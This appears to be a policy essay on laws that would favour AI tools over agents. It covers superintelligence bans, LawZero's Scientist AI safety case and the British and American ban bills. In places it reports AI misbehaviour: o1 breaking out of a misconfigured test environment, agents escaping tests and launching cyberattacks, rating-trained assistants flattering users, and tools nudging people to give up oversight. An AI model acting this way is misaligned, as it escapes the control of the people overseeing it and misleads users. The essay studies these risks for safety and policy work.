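The Future of Life Institute's February 2025 proposal has the same five tiers as Aguirre's but is more specific about the evidence required. Systems in RT-1 need a safety audit, systems in RT-2 need a numerical limit on the risk of major harm, and systems in RT-3 need a formal proof that they meet their specifications. The institute defines tool AI as AI that people can control with the degree of assurance its tier requires. Under this definition, an AGI with the required proof would be a tool no matter how little its owner supervised it.

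For RT-2, the institute takes the nuclear industry as its model, where US regulators require a study estimating the yearly risk of a meltdown at less than one in a million. Testing alone can hardly show that an AI system's risk is that low. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million tasks, testers would have to run it on about three million realistic tasks and see no failures.

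A limit for each copy would also permit more accidents as sales grow. Suppose that a million copies are running, that each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing major harm in a year, and that they fail independently. The chance of at least one such event in the year is then

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

So the limit would have to cover all the copies together. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so they would also tend to fail at the same time, which could make a single event much larger.

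For now, the demand for proof amounts to a ban on RT-3 systems. In 2025, Aguirre wrote that such proofs were possible only for quite short programs and simple properties. AI systems have since become far better at writing formal proofs, but a proof also needs an exact statement of what it should establish. The institute wants a proof that an AGI will never resist being turned off. Engineers can define an off switch in code, but it is much harder to define every way an agent might keep someone from using it through persuasion, payment or deception.

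### Bans on superintelligence

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti of the nonprofit ControlAI and several co-authors, proposes that governments first ban superintelligence for at least 20 years, build international institutions that keep the ban stable, and then develop the science needed for powerful AI under human control. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti said that governments need about 20 years to build institutions. Choosing a number also meant that he and his co-authors had to ask whether their measures would hold for that long.

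Miotti explained three of the plan's rules. The first forbids AI systems from improving other AI systems. It applies only to "found systems", which developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing them by hand. Under this rule, OpenAI could not let GPT-4 contribute considerably to developing GPT-5, but its staff could use AI to transcribe a meeting about GPT-5.

Readers who discussed *A Narrow Path* online objected that "found systems" include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI product. One expected the rule to be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to have much effect. The rule would be more disruptive now than when Miotti proposed it, because Claude already leads part of Anthropic's AI research.

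Another proposed rule would forbid systems that can break out of their environment. Miotti gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, whose testers had set up a security exercise incorrectly. The model gained control of part of the surrounding system and started a new environment where it could complete the task. It got past one of the boundaries around it but did not leave the server.

The last of the three forbids "unbounded" systems, meaning those whose developers can't say before release what the system will be unable to do. A program that only reads cancer scans would easily comply. Miotti would also allow general systems if their developers can rule out specific dangers, by whatever method they choose. For example, they could show that the training data contained no chemistry.

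None of these rules requires a person to approve anything, and an agent with known limits could satisfy all three. The rules might still favour narrow products, because limits are easier to demonstrate for a narrow system. Miotti wants AI to remain a tool that serves people, but he also expects machines to do the vast majority of today's work even without superintelligence.

Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, but notes that it is more centralised than his own plan and would take more political will, since a single international body would carry out all frontier development. In a later brief for lawmakers, ControlAI asks for something closer to ordinary regulation: a national regulator, three levels of licence for models above certain compute thresholds, and a ban on capabilities such as unauthorised replication and autonomous self-improvement.

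The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. They welcome the benefits that AI tools may bring, but they don't ask for any rule that favours tools over agents less powerful than superintelligence. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026 repeats the demand for a prohibition. Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* also draws the line at superintelligence, dividing the field into people who would race to build it "safely" and people who would not race at all.

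A ban on superintelligence can also cover less capable systems if it prohibits the steps that lead there. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would oblige governments to forbid activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it. Some 2026 bills similarly restrict "precursors", meaning capabilities or activities that could lead to superintelligence. Such rules might cover many of today's agents, especially those that do AI research, because of what the agents could lead to rather than because they act without approval.

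Other advocates would settle for delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants governments to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade. The group fears it could otherwise take a single year.

### What the bans would leave on the market

In a 2025 scenario for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers imagine that by 2035 people have gained many of the benefits they expected from AGI through powerful systems with limited agency. The announcement, *Two new AI futures mapped out*, presents the scenario as a starting point for criticism, not a prediction or an endorsement. Nearly every expert Petrini and Erkers interviewed preferred such a future, at least for the near term. However, they asked the experts what would follow from developing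 tools, not whether companies would choose to develop them.

| Proposal | What the law would require | Kind of rule | Agents that could remain on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Stricter licences for each strong property, and a ban above the compute caps | Favours some designs and forbids the largest systems | Narrow or weak ones, and others with an approved safety case |
| *The Hopium Wars* | National safety standards, with AGI on hold until it meets them | Sets a result and leaves the design open | Any that people can control |
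| Future of Life Institute standards | Audits, risk limits or formal proof, depending on the tier | Sets a result and leaves the design open | Any with the required evidence |
| *A Narrow Path* | No superintelligence for 20 years, and no self-improving, escaping or unbounded systems | Forbids capabilities | Those with known limits |
| Foresight scenario | Nothing | Imagines tools in place of AGI | Those with limited agency |
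| Statement on Superintelligence | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Forbids a capability and expects tools to remain | Any short of superintelligence |

These proposals are less independent of one another than they appear in the table. The Future of Life Institute published or organised several of them, and Aguirre, one of its founders, also contributed to the Foresight scenario.

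A ban that covered only superintelligence would do little to help the company that sells the approval assistant. Its rival's trip agent is far from superintelligent, so it would stay on the market and keep winning customers.

Aguirre's tiers would affect the trip agent, at least if it ran on a general, expert-level model. But his wording would put both products in RT-3, because the approval assistant's button is easy to remove. The button would help only as part of a safety case. Under the Future of Life Institute's wording, the button might move the approval assistant down to RT-2 and give it an advantage over the trip agent, but only until customers automated the button press.

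## Can an AI be built without agency and kept that way?

A law can favour tool-like AI only if developers can build capable systems that are not agents and that stay that way once people use them. The most detailed design for such a system is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero that June to build it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, philanthropists gave LawZero $40 million.

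### Where unplanned goals come from

LawZero wants to avoid implicit agency, which *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines as goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify and may be unable to detect from the system's answers. The paper traces it to the two main stages of training. Language models first learn to imitate text by people who had goals of their own, including staying alive. Developers then reward answers that human raters like, which selects answers for their effect on the rater. A travel assistant trained on customer ratings might praise whatever hotel the customer had already chosen.

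Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system, and a system is goal-directed if it favours some outcomes over others. Scientist AI is meant to be very intelligent, with few affordances and little goal-directedness. Aguirre's test is different because it is based on how much a system can do without oversight. For example, an assistant that lists hotels and quietly favours those paying a commission has almost no autonomy, but it is goal-directed.

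### How Scientist AI would answer a question

The original proposal, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, has two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system keeps many theories at once and weights them by Bayes' rule:

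weight after the data ∝ weight before the data × probability the theory gave to the data

answer = sum over all theories of (weight × probability the theory gives to the answer)

Suppose a traveller asks whether the morning flight to Lisbon will be more than an hour late. One theory is that only bad weather delays it, which would make it late on 10% of days. Another is that the airline has too few crews, which would make it late on 40%. The system starts with a weight of 80% on the weather theory because it is simpler, then learns that the flight was late on four of the last ten days. The crew theory makes that record about 22 times as likely as the weather theory does, so the weights become 15% for weather and 85% for crews. The answer is 0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 40%, or about 35%.

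Keeping the less likely theories matters most when one of them predicts serious harm. If a theory with a weight of 10% implies that a drug will kill the patient, the system estimates at least a 10% chance of death, while a system that kept only its most likely theory might estimate no chance at all.

No computer could list every theory that might explain the world's text and measurements, so a neural network has to approximate the result. In the 2026 version, this network is called the Predictor. It takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. For harder questions, another component generates intermediate statements, like the steps in a sketch of a proof. The Predictor estimates the probability of each one, and the system averages over several sketches. Fornasiere and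 colleagues argue that this other component need not be trustworthy, because the Predictor checks its statements.

Before training, software rewrites the data to separate facts from claims. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven results count as facts. Everything else is recorded as something somebody said. If a hotel's website says in 2026 that it is the quietest in Lisbon, the data records as fact only that the website made this claim that year. The Predictor separately estimates whether the hotel is quiet, using guests' complaints and noise readings. A thousand copies of the claim would teach the Predictor about the hotel's marketing but very little about its noise. Existing language models learned from unsorted text, so the design calls for training the Predictor from scratch.

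Training must also never reward the Predictor for what happens after it answers. Otherwise it could learn to make its own forecasts come true, as a forecast that a flight will sell out can by prompting travellers to book. Bostrom saw this as one of the dangers of oracles. LawZero therefore wants the Predictor to learn only from a fixed set of past data, a condition it calls consequence invariance. Developers may add later events to the data for a future model, but they may not choose between versions of the current model based on how their forecasts turned out.

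Bengio and colleagues also define this condition mathematically. When two futures are equally likely under the system's starting assumptions, swapping their labels everywhere must leave training unchanged, so training cannot favour a Predictor for steering towards one of them. They illustrate a gap in the condition with a number that drifts up or down a line. Mirror symmetry prevents the Predictor from drawing the number towards 5 from both sides, but not towards zero, because zero stays in place when the line flips.

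The Predictor still has to foresee the effects of its own answers. Developers train it to predict what would happen if the system released a given figure. Suppose the chance that a flight sells out is 20% plus 0.6 times the released forecast. The only forecast that stays correct after release is 50%. In other cases, more than one forecast would stay correct. A 5% forecast of a bank failure might be correct because it keeps depositors calm, and a 95% forecast might also be correct because it makes them panic. Whoever picks the figure largely determines whether the bank fails. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the scaffold, under written rules that people can audit.

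The scaffold also contains a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is with the answer and without it, and stays silent if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

where the designers choose α. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a procedure would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds by about 42.

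### What the safety case proves

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that understated harm would let its dangerous answers through. LawZero's safety case addresses this danger. It calls a Predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it raises the odds of some serious harm by more than a limit the designers set. The harm might be that people lose the ability to shut the system down. The main result is

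P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Untrained networks with random parameters can be grouped into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous networks in any band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

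The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes C exists and then adds up the bands. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harm, so training would concentrate on dangerous Predictors only by accident.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users to do them severe damage. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They stress that the 1% is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

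However, the errors could easily share a cause. A network that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of Predictors had learned this, the share of dangerous Predictors would be 1%. The paper's appendix similarly allows that dangerous Predictors may be far more common if networks can vary in harmful ways without losing much accuracy. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an error would conflict with other evidence, and that training penalises these conflicts. This reply is reasonable for flattery, whose effects researchers have documented, but less so for harms that nobody has yet observed.

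| What the safety case assumes | What supports it so far |
|---|---|
| Software can sort the world's text into facts and claims | A list of requirements, but no finished method |
| The Predictor understands factual statements even in fields where nearly all the data are claims | Informal arguments, with proposed tests using paraphrases and contradictions |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of accuracy | An argument from coordination |
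| Training does not make them much more common | The absence of any reward for consequences |
| An ideal Predictor behind the guardrail would be safe over a long series of answers | Nothing general: developers must check it for each use |
| Nobody has chosen the data or starting assumptions to cause harm | Nothing: deliberate manipulation is outside the analysis |

Experiments could more easily refute parts of this than confirm them. Researchers could train many Predictors and search among those of similar accuracy for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R is not small, but finding none might only mean that the researchers had searched badly.

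The ideal answers are also only as good as the data. If nothing in the data reveals that a chemical is toxic, an honest Predictor will predict that it is safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore excludes honest one-off mistakes from the safety case, as well as deliberate misuse and agents that people build on top of the Predictor. According to the announcement, there is also no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but this refers only to the accuracy of predictions, not to whether a Scientist AI could match an agent on usefulness or cost.

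### What LawZero has built

LawZero does not yet have a product that a law could require. Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. The experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests whether existing models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families can detect when someone has disturbed their internal activity. The results are relevant to AI safety, but the paper doesn't test the Scientist AI design.

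Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail on other companies' agents. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the immediate goal as a tool that attaches to existing models, with a new model as a later possibility. A government could therefore require independent guardrails on agents some time before it could require Scientist AI in place of agents.

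### When the best plan is to free the tool

*Tools want to become agents*, a 2014 LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, describes one way a tool could become an agent. Suppose people ask a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources they have. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective. For many goals, the best plan will be to let the tool pursue the goal directly.

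A company might ask the listing assistant how to cut its travel costs by a fifth. The best answer could well be to give the assistant a company card and let it book at three in the morning, when fares are low. The assistant could suggest this without any hidden wish for freedom. Armstrong added that the plan might not mention agency, and might simply get people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its recommendations.

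Honesty does not solve this problem, because the advice may be correct. A Scientist AI could truthfully report an 80% chance that handing over the card would save the money. Its guardrail could block that answer if the designers had listed loss of human oversight among the harms, as Bengio and colleagues do in one of their examples. But people usually give up oversight gradually. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that raises the odds of harm by 5% or more, and each of 100 answers raises them by 1%. The guardrail releases all 100, and if the effects multiply, the odds rise to 2.7 times their original level. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a risk budget for the whole series, but leave the details to future work.

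### Putting a predictor in a loop

Programmers can also turn a tool into an agent without asking its advice, as they did with chat models in 2023. They write a scaffold that stores a goal, lists possible actions and uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve the goal. The scaffold carries out the best one, records the result and starts again. This is Karnofsky's calculation with the execution step restored. If the scaffold compares 20 actions at each of 50 steps, it needs 1,000 predictions. The predictor's parameters never change and it gains no stake in the outcome, but the whole system pursues a goal over many steps.

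Bengio and colleagues note that a system may be agentic even if its Predictor is not, and LawZero is researching such systems itself. *AI Safety* (2026) describes one in which the scaffold receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts the consequences.

Separating the goal from the Predictor still has some value. An auditor can read the goal in the code, and the Predictor has no goal of its own that would bias its forecasts to suit the plan. An agent trained end to end offers neither advantage. But whoever writes the scaffold can leave out the guardrail.

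It is unclear how good these agents would be. A scaffold that looks only one step ahead will miss good plans that start badly, and comparing whole plans takes many more predictions. An agent trained end to end may also have learned useful habits that no programmer thought to write down. The scaffold may therefore be slower or less capable, but it is easy to try once a good predictor exists.

### When people stop reading

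The approval assistant can become an agent without any new code if the traveller keeps approving its proposals but stops reading them. Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* provides some evidence from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady across releases of new models, so better models probably don't explain all of it.

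Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which may be a better use of their attention. The people who reach 750 sessions are probably those who trusted the agent most from the start, so the study doesn't show how much experience changes any one person.

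Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of its requests for permission. Users may be approving without thinking, or most of the requests may be fine. Researchers could find out by including some requests that should be refused and counting how many of them users catch.

Psychologists have run similar experiments for decades on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. Those without an automated aid noticed 97% of the important events, while those with a usually reliable aid noticed only 59% of the same events when it failed to alert them.

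Experience reduces automation bias, but even experienced people make many more errors when the suggestion they are given is wrong. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

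A rule that requires a person to approve every payment may produce approvals without much review. The problem is likely to grow as systems improve, because reviewers will have less practice at finding errors and less reason to expect them. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into luggage scans, so that screeners regularly have something to find. An employer could similarly plant faulty proposals and measure how many its staff approve, although this would take up some of the time the AI saves.

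### Whether competence brings goals with it

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that developers can separate ability from agency. In his 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, he argues that long tasks run into unforeseen obstacles, so a system that completes them must notice each obstacle and find a way around it. Soares calls this "wanting" the result, and means only that the system keeps steering towards it, whatever its internal workings.

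For example, a system might have to get a traveller to Lisbon during an airline strike. It tries another airline, finds no seats, books a train to Madrid, and switches to a bus when the line floods. Anything that reliably gets the traveller there acts as though it wants the traveller to arrive, and this part of the argument is true almost by definition.

More worryingly, Soares claims that the system may want something other than what its developers intended. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that training on hard tasks strengthens whatever internal processes lead to success. Many different goals could produce the same successes during training but lead to different behavior later, when the system has more freedom. If so, a law that banned agents but permitted very capable tools would still allow agents, classified as tools.

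Bengio agrees that current training produces goal-seeking. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he blamed imitation of human writing and reinforcement learning for agents escaping their test environments and launching cyberattacks. He expects such behaviour to become more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers change how they train the most advanced models. The two disagree about whether any other kind of training can produce great ability.

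In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues answer an objection close to Soares's by separating the part of the system that acts from the part that must be honest. In the Lisbon example, the scaffold would supply the persistence by keeping "arrive by Thursday" as a written goal and requesting new predictions after each setback. The whole system would "want", in Soares's sense, the traveller to arrive, but people would have chosen that goal and could read it.

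There is some evidence that a system can be good at prediction without being much of an agent. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* cites a 2024 paper in which Margaret Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning makes language models behave more like coherent agents but predict the full range of human text less accurately. This finding doesn't show that a predictor with a hand-written scaffold could manage work that takes a person weeks.

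The answer is weakest where the scaffold itself has to learn. Research involves deciding which question to ask next and which source to search, and no programmer can write rules for every case. Bengio and colleagues would train any component that makes these choices only to improve the Predictor's accuracy. But such a component would still pursue a goal over many steps, and controlling more computers or better sensors would help it reach that goal. Bengio and colleagues don't cover the design of full agents in their paper, and they warn that training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure they want to remove.

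A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argued that a powerful predictor will form hypotheses about itself, and that any mismatch between its model and the world could act like a persistent goal, even if the predictor had no hidden aims. According to the safety case, errors are dangerous only if they are coordinated, but this argument again depends on R being small.

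If scaffolds around honest predictors can do long tasks nearly as well as end-to-end trained agents, governments could usefully require Bengio's design. But if long tasks require training by trial and error, as Branwen's argument about learning suggests, developers would have to choose between an AI that can do those tasks and one that is guaranteed to lack agency.

### The risks of a tool that stays a tool

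A tool with no goals of its own has no motive to refuse harmful requests. LawZero acknowledges that the Predictor can forecast whether an action would violate a moral principle but isn't motivated to follow the principle. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore want to restrict and regulate access. They suggest a public version could refuse questions about how people or other agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. A second copy of the system would filter out other dangerous requests.

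These restrictions protect the public only from people who use the system through its official interface. Someone who stole the Predictor's parameters could ask it anything. The filter would also have to detect when a harmless question is part of a harmful project. For example, a chemist could ask about the temperature of a reaction in one session and the purity of a solvent in another.

Restricting access also gives power to whoever controls it. The designers decide which harms the guardrail blocks, and the owner of an unrestricted copy could use it to outmanoeuvre rivals in business, politics or war. Bengio and colleagues list extreme concentration of power as a harm the guardrail could cover, but their theorem addresses only a Predictor that misleads people, so it offers no protection against an owner who turns the guardrail off and acts on honest answers. A tool might make it easier to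 concentrate power, because it could replace many of the thousands of analysts and planners an owner once needed, who could have refused to help.

Finally, capable tools make it easier to build agents later. A system that can forecast the consequences of any action can already do most of what planning requires, and a loop can use those forecasts to choose actions. The original proposal by Bengio and colleagues lists helping researchers build superintelligent AI more safely as one of the main uses of Scientist AI. If tools keep improving for ten years under a ban on agents, anyone who then breaks the ban will have ten years of progress in prediction to build on, and may need to add little more than a scaffold.

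## Can a law tell a tool from an agent?

A mandate helps the company that sells the approval assistant only if the law treats that product better than a rival's trip agent. Legislators can draw the line by how developers build a system, by what the system can do, or by what people let it do. Existing laws and recent bills use all three tests, mostly for purposes other than favouring tools, and the tests often classify the same product differently.

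### Construction, capability and use

A construction test might forbid reinforcement learning on whole tasks. It would cover the trip agent if its developer had trained it that way, but not an identical service that another company built from a chat model and a scaffold.

A capability test might forbid any system that can book a trip by itself. It would probably also cover the approval assistant, because the software behind the payment button can already book the whole trip by itself.

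A use test might require the traveller to approve every purchase above €100. This separates the two products only as long as the traveller reads what they approve.

An inspector can use the developer's records to check how a product was built before it goes on sale. Checking what the product can do requires laboratory tests, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. Inspectors can see how it is used only after the sale, in customers' logs, and two customers may use the same product in opposite ways.

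The European Union's AI Act of 2024 begins with a test of how a system is built. It covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition separates AI from ordinary software that follows rules people wrote, but it doesn't separate tools from agents, because "varying levels" includes both the listing assistant and the trip agent. The two superintelligence bills of September 2026 rely mainly on tests of capability, and the EU's data protection law relies on a test of use.

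### The British bill and "nominal" control

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), he used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Such bills seldom become law without government support, and the government opposes this one. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first full debate, for 13 November.

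The campaign group behind the bill had already written a complete draft with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. MPs often publish the full wording of a Ten Minute Rule bill later, so Parliament's version may differ from the draft described here.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously harm British security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The system doesn't have to be generally smarter than people, so a narrow program that disabled police communications and adapted to every repair might qualify.

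The draft also restricts three kinds of precursors. "Resources" are inputs such as computing power. "Skills" are capabilities that suggest a system is approaching superintelligence, and clause 5 lists four: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. "Accelerants" are research goals that would bring superintelligence closer, and clause 6 lists one, automated AI research.

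A system has a precursor skill only if it can exercise the skill "independently". Under clause 5, human involvement doesn't count if it is "nominal or perfunctory", if people only supply resources, access or labour at the system's direction, or if they otherwise lack meaningful control over the important steps.

Suppose a chat model with no access to tools can plan a break-in to a company's network. A user who knows nothing about hacking copies each command into a terminal and pastes the result back. All the hacking skill comes from the model, and the user only carries out its instructions. The model is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but clause 5 treats it like an agent because the user isn't deciding anything.

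An approval button doesn't necessarily help either. The test under clause 5 is whether the system *can* exercise the skill with only nominal human involvement. A coding assistant that waits for a click will run the command once the programmer clicks, whether or not they have read it. If it could break into a network with a hundred careless clicks, it has the skill independently, even if most programmers are careful.

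The clause favours tools that depend on an expert. A security company could improve a program that finds weaknesses only when an expert chooses the target and the method, because such a program has no independent skill. Improving a program that breaks in by itself could be a crime, and the company's good intentions would be no defence. But a developer who starts with a general model can rarely show that it would fail without expert direction.

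Under Clause 6, by contrast, an AI system doing AI research has "material autonomy" if it determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them "in advance of each material stage". So the same system can be lawful in a laboratory whose staff approve each stage beforehand and unlawful in one whose staff only read a report afterwards.

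The two clauses also differ on what counts as human control. Clause 5 disregards nominal involvement, but clause 6 requires only that a person "specified or approved" the work. A court might decide that approval means real review, but a defendant would argue that ControlAI spelled out that requirement in clause 5 and left it out of clause 6.

| Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
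| Developing superintelligence or helping others to develop it | Intent or recklessness | Life imprisonment; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Deploying or operating superintelligence | Intent | The same |
| Pursuing automated AI research with material autonomy | Intent | The same |
| Ignoring required precautions against precursor skills | No reasonable excuse | A fine that ministers would set by regulation |
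| Concealing information or obstructing inspectors | Intent | Two years in prison |

For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the 10% fine would be £2 billion. A court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about £2.7 million, for each day the offence continued. After a conviction for developing or deploying superintelligence, the court would also have to order the forfeiture of the relevant models and, usually, their destruction.

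The first offence is broader than its name suggests, because any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence. If a developer's work produces such an improvement, the work is presumed under clause 8 to have carried a substantial risk. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer gave the risk too little thought, or went ahead when a reasonable person would not have. Training a model to repair software may well make it better at attacking software, so developers could need a legal defence for ordinary progress in programming.

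The money skill could also cover everyday products. It includes controlling enough money to buy services, which the trip agent does each time it reserves a hotel. The company's best defence would be to argue that a precursor skill must also be a sign of approaching superintelligence, and that getting better at booking hotels is not such a sign.

The draft restricts selling and using agents much less than building them. Selling or running an agent with precursor skills would not in itself be an offence, as long as the agent fell short of superintelligence. Work done wholly outside the United Kingdom is also exempt. A British travel company could therefore buy a trip agent from an American developer even if it would have been illegal for the developer to build it in London. Ministers could order the company to stop using it for up to six months at a time, but only if a precursor skill had reached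 or was approaching a level that threatened national security.

Parliament would also have to correct some drafting errors. For example, the clause that sets the fine for ignoring precautions refers to the wrong subsection.

### The American bill and its six precursors

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

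The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's proposal changed during September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, came out before the bill itself and covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have included artificial general intelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill as introduced covers any system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. It also covers any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

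Neither part of the definition depends on autonomy. Even an oracle would be superintelligent under this bill if it outperformed people at most mental tasks. An earlier bill, U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), comes closer to describing an agent because it defines superintelligence partly by the ability to work autonomously for long periods. It would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI.

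The 2026 bill would affect today's products mainly through its list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which its sponsors say "could lead to" superintelligence. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of them, and a company's internal use would count as deployment. The libertarian magazine Reason reports that the first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and that another is the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

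Most of these traits are as likely in a tool as in an agent. "Uplift" means help that a system gives people, so a program that only answers chemistry questions can provide it. A chat model can greatly accelerate AI research by giving good advice to researchers who make every decision themselves. A listing assistant that learned to write misleading hotel descriptions would deceive humans. Unlike ControlAI, Sanders and Casar don't make these traits depend on what the system can do "independently", so a developer would gain little by keeping a person in charge. If the approval assistant and the trip agent ran on the same model, the bill would probably ban both or neither.

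Separately, the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and Roll Call reports that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and the sponsors' early summary proposed a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

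Del Schlangen argued in Reason in November that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The sponsors had written in their press release that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", two of the traits the bill forbids. Lawyers might argue over whether the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen pointed out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. Schlangen also objected that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, the process Casar most wants to stop, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless conduct as well as deliberate violations.

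The sponsors only partly deny the first charge. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. But Sanders called it irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced when their leaders admit they are losing control. On this view, the purpose of the bill is to cover the strongest current models. The sponsors also compare its prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which is a crime even if no one uses the weapons. The comparison is weaker for a trait such as deceiving humans, which a very limited chatbot can have.

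Schlangen's objection is stronger as a criticism of the bill's drafting. If "could lead to" covers any step towards superintelligence, it covers much of computer science. If only the six listed traits matter, the bill needs a threshold for each one, such as how secure a computer system a model must be able to break into. Without thresholds, prosecutors would decide which of many similar models were illegal.

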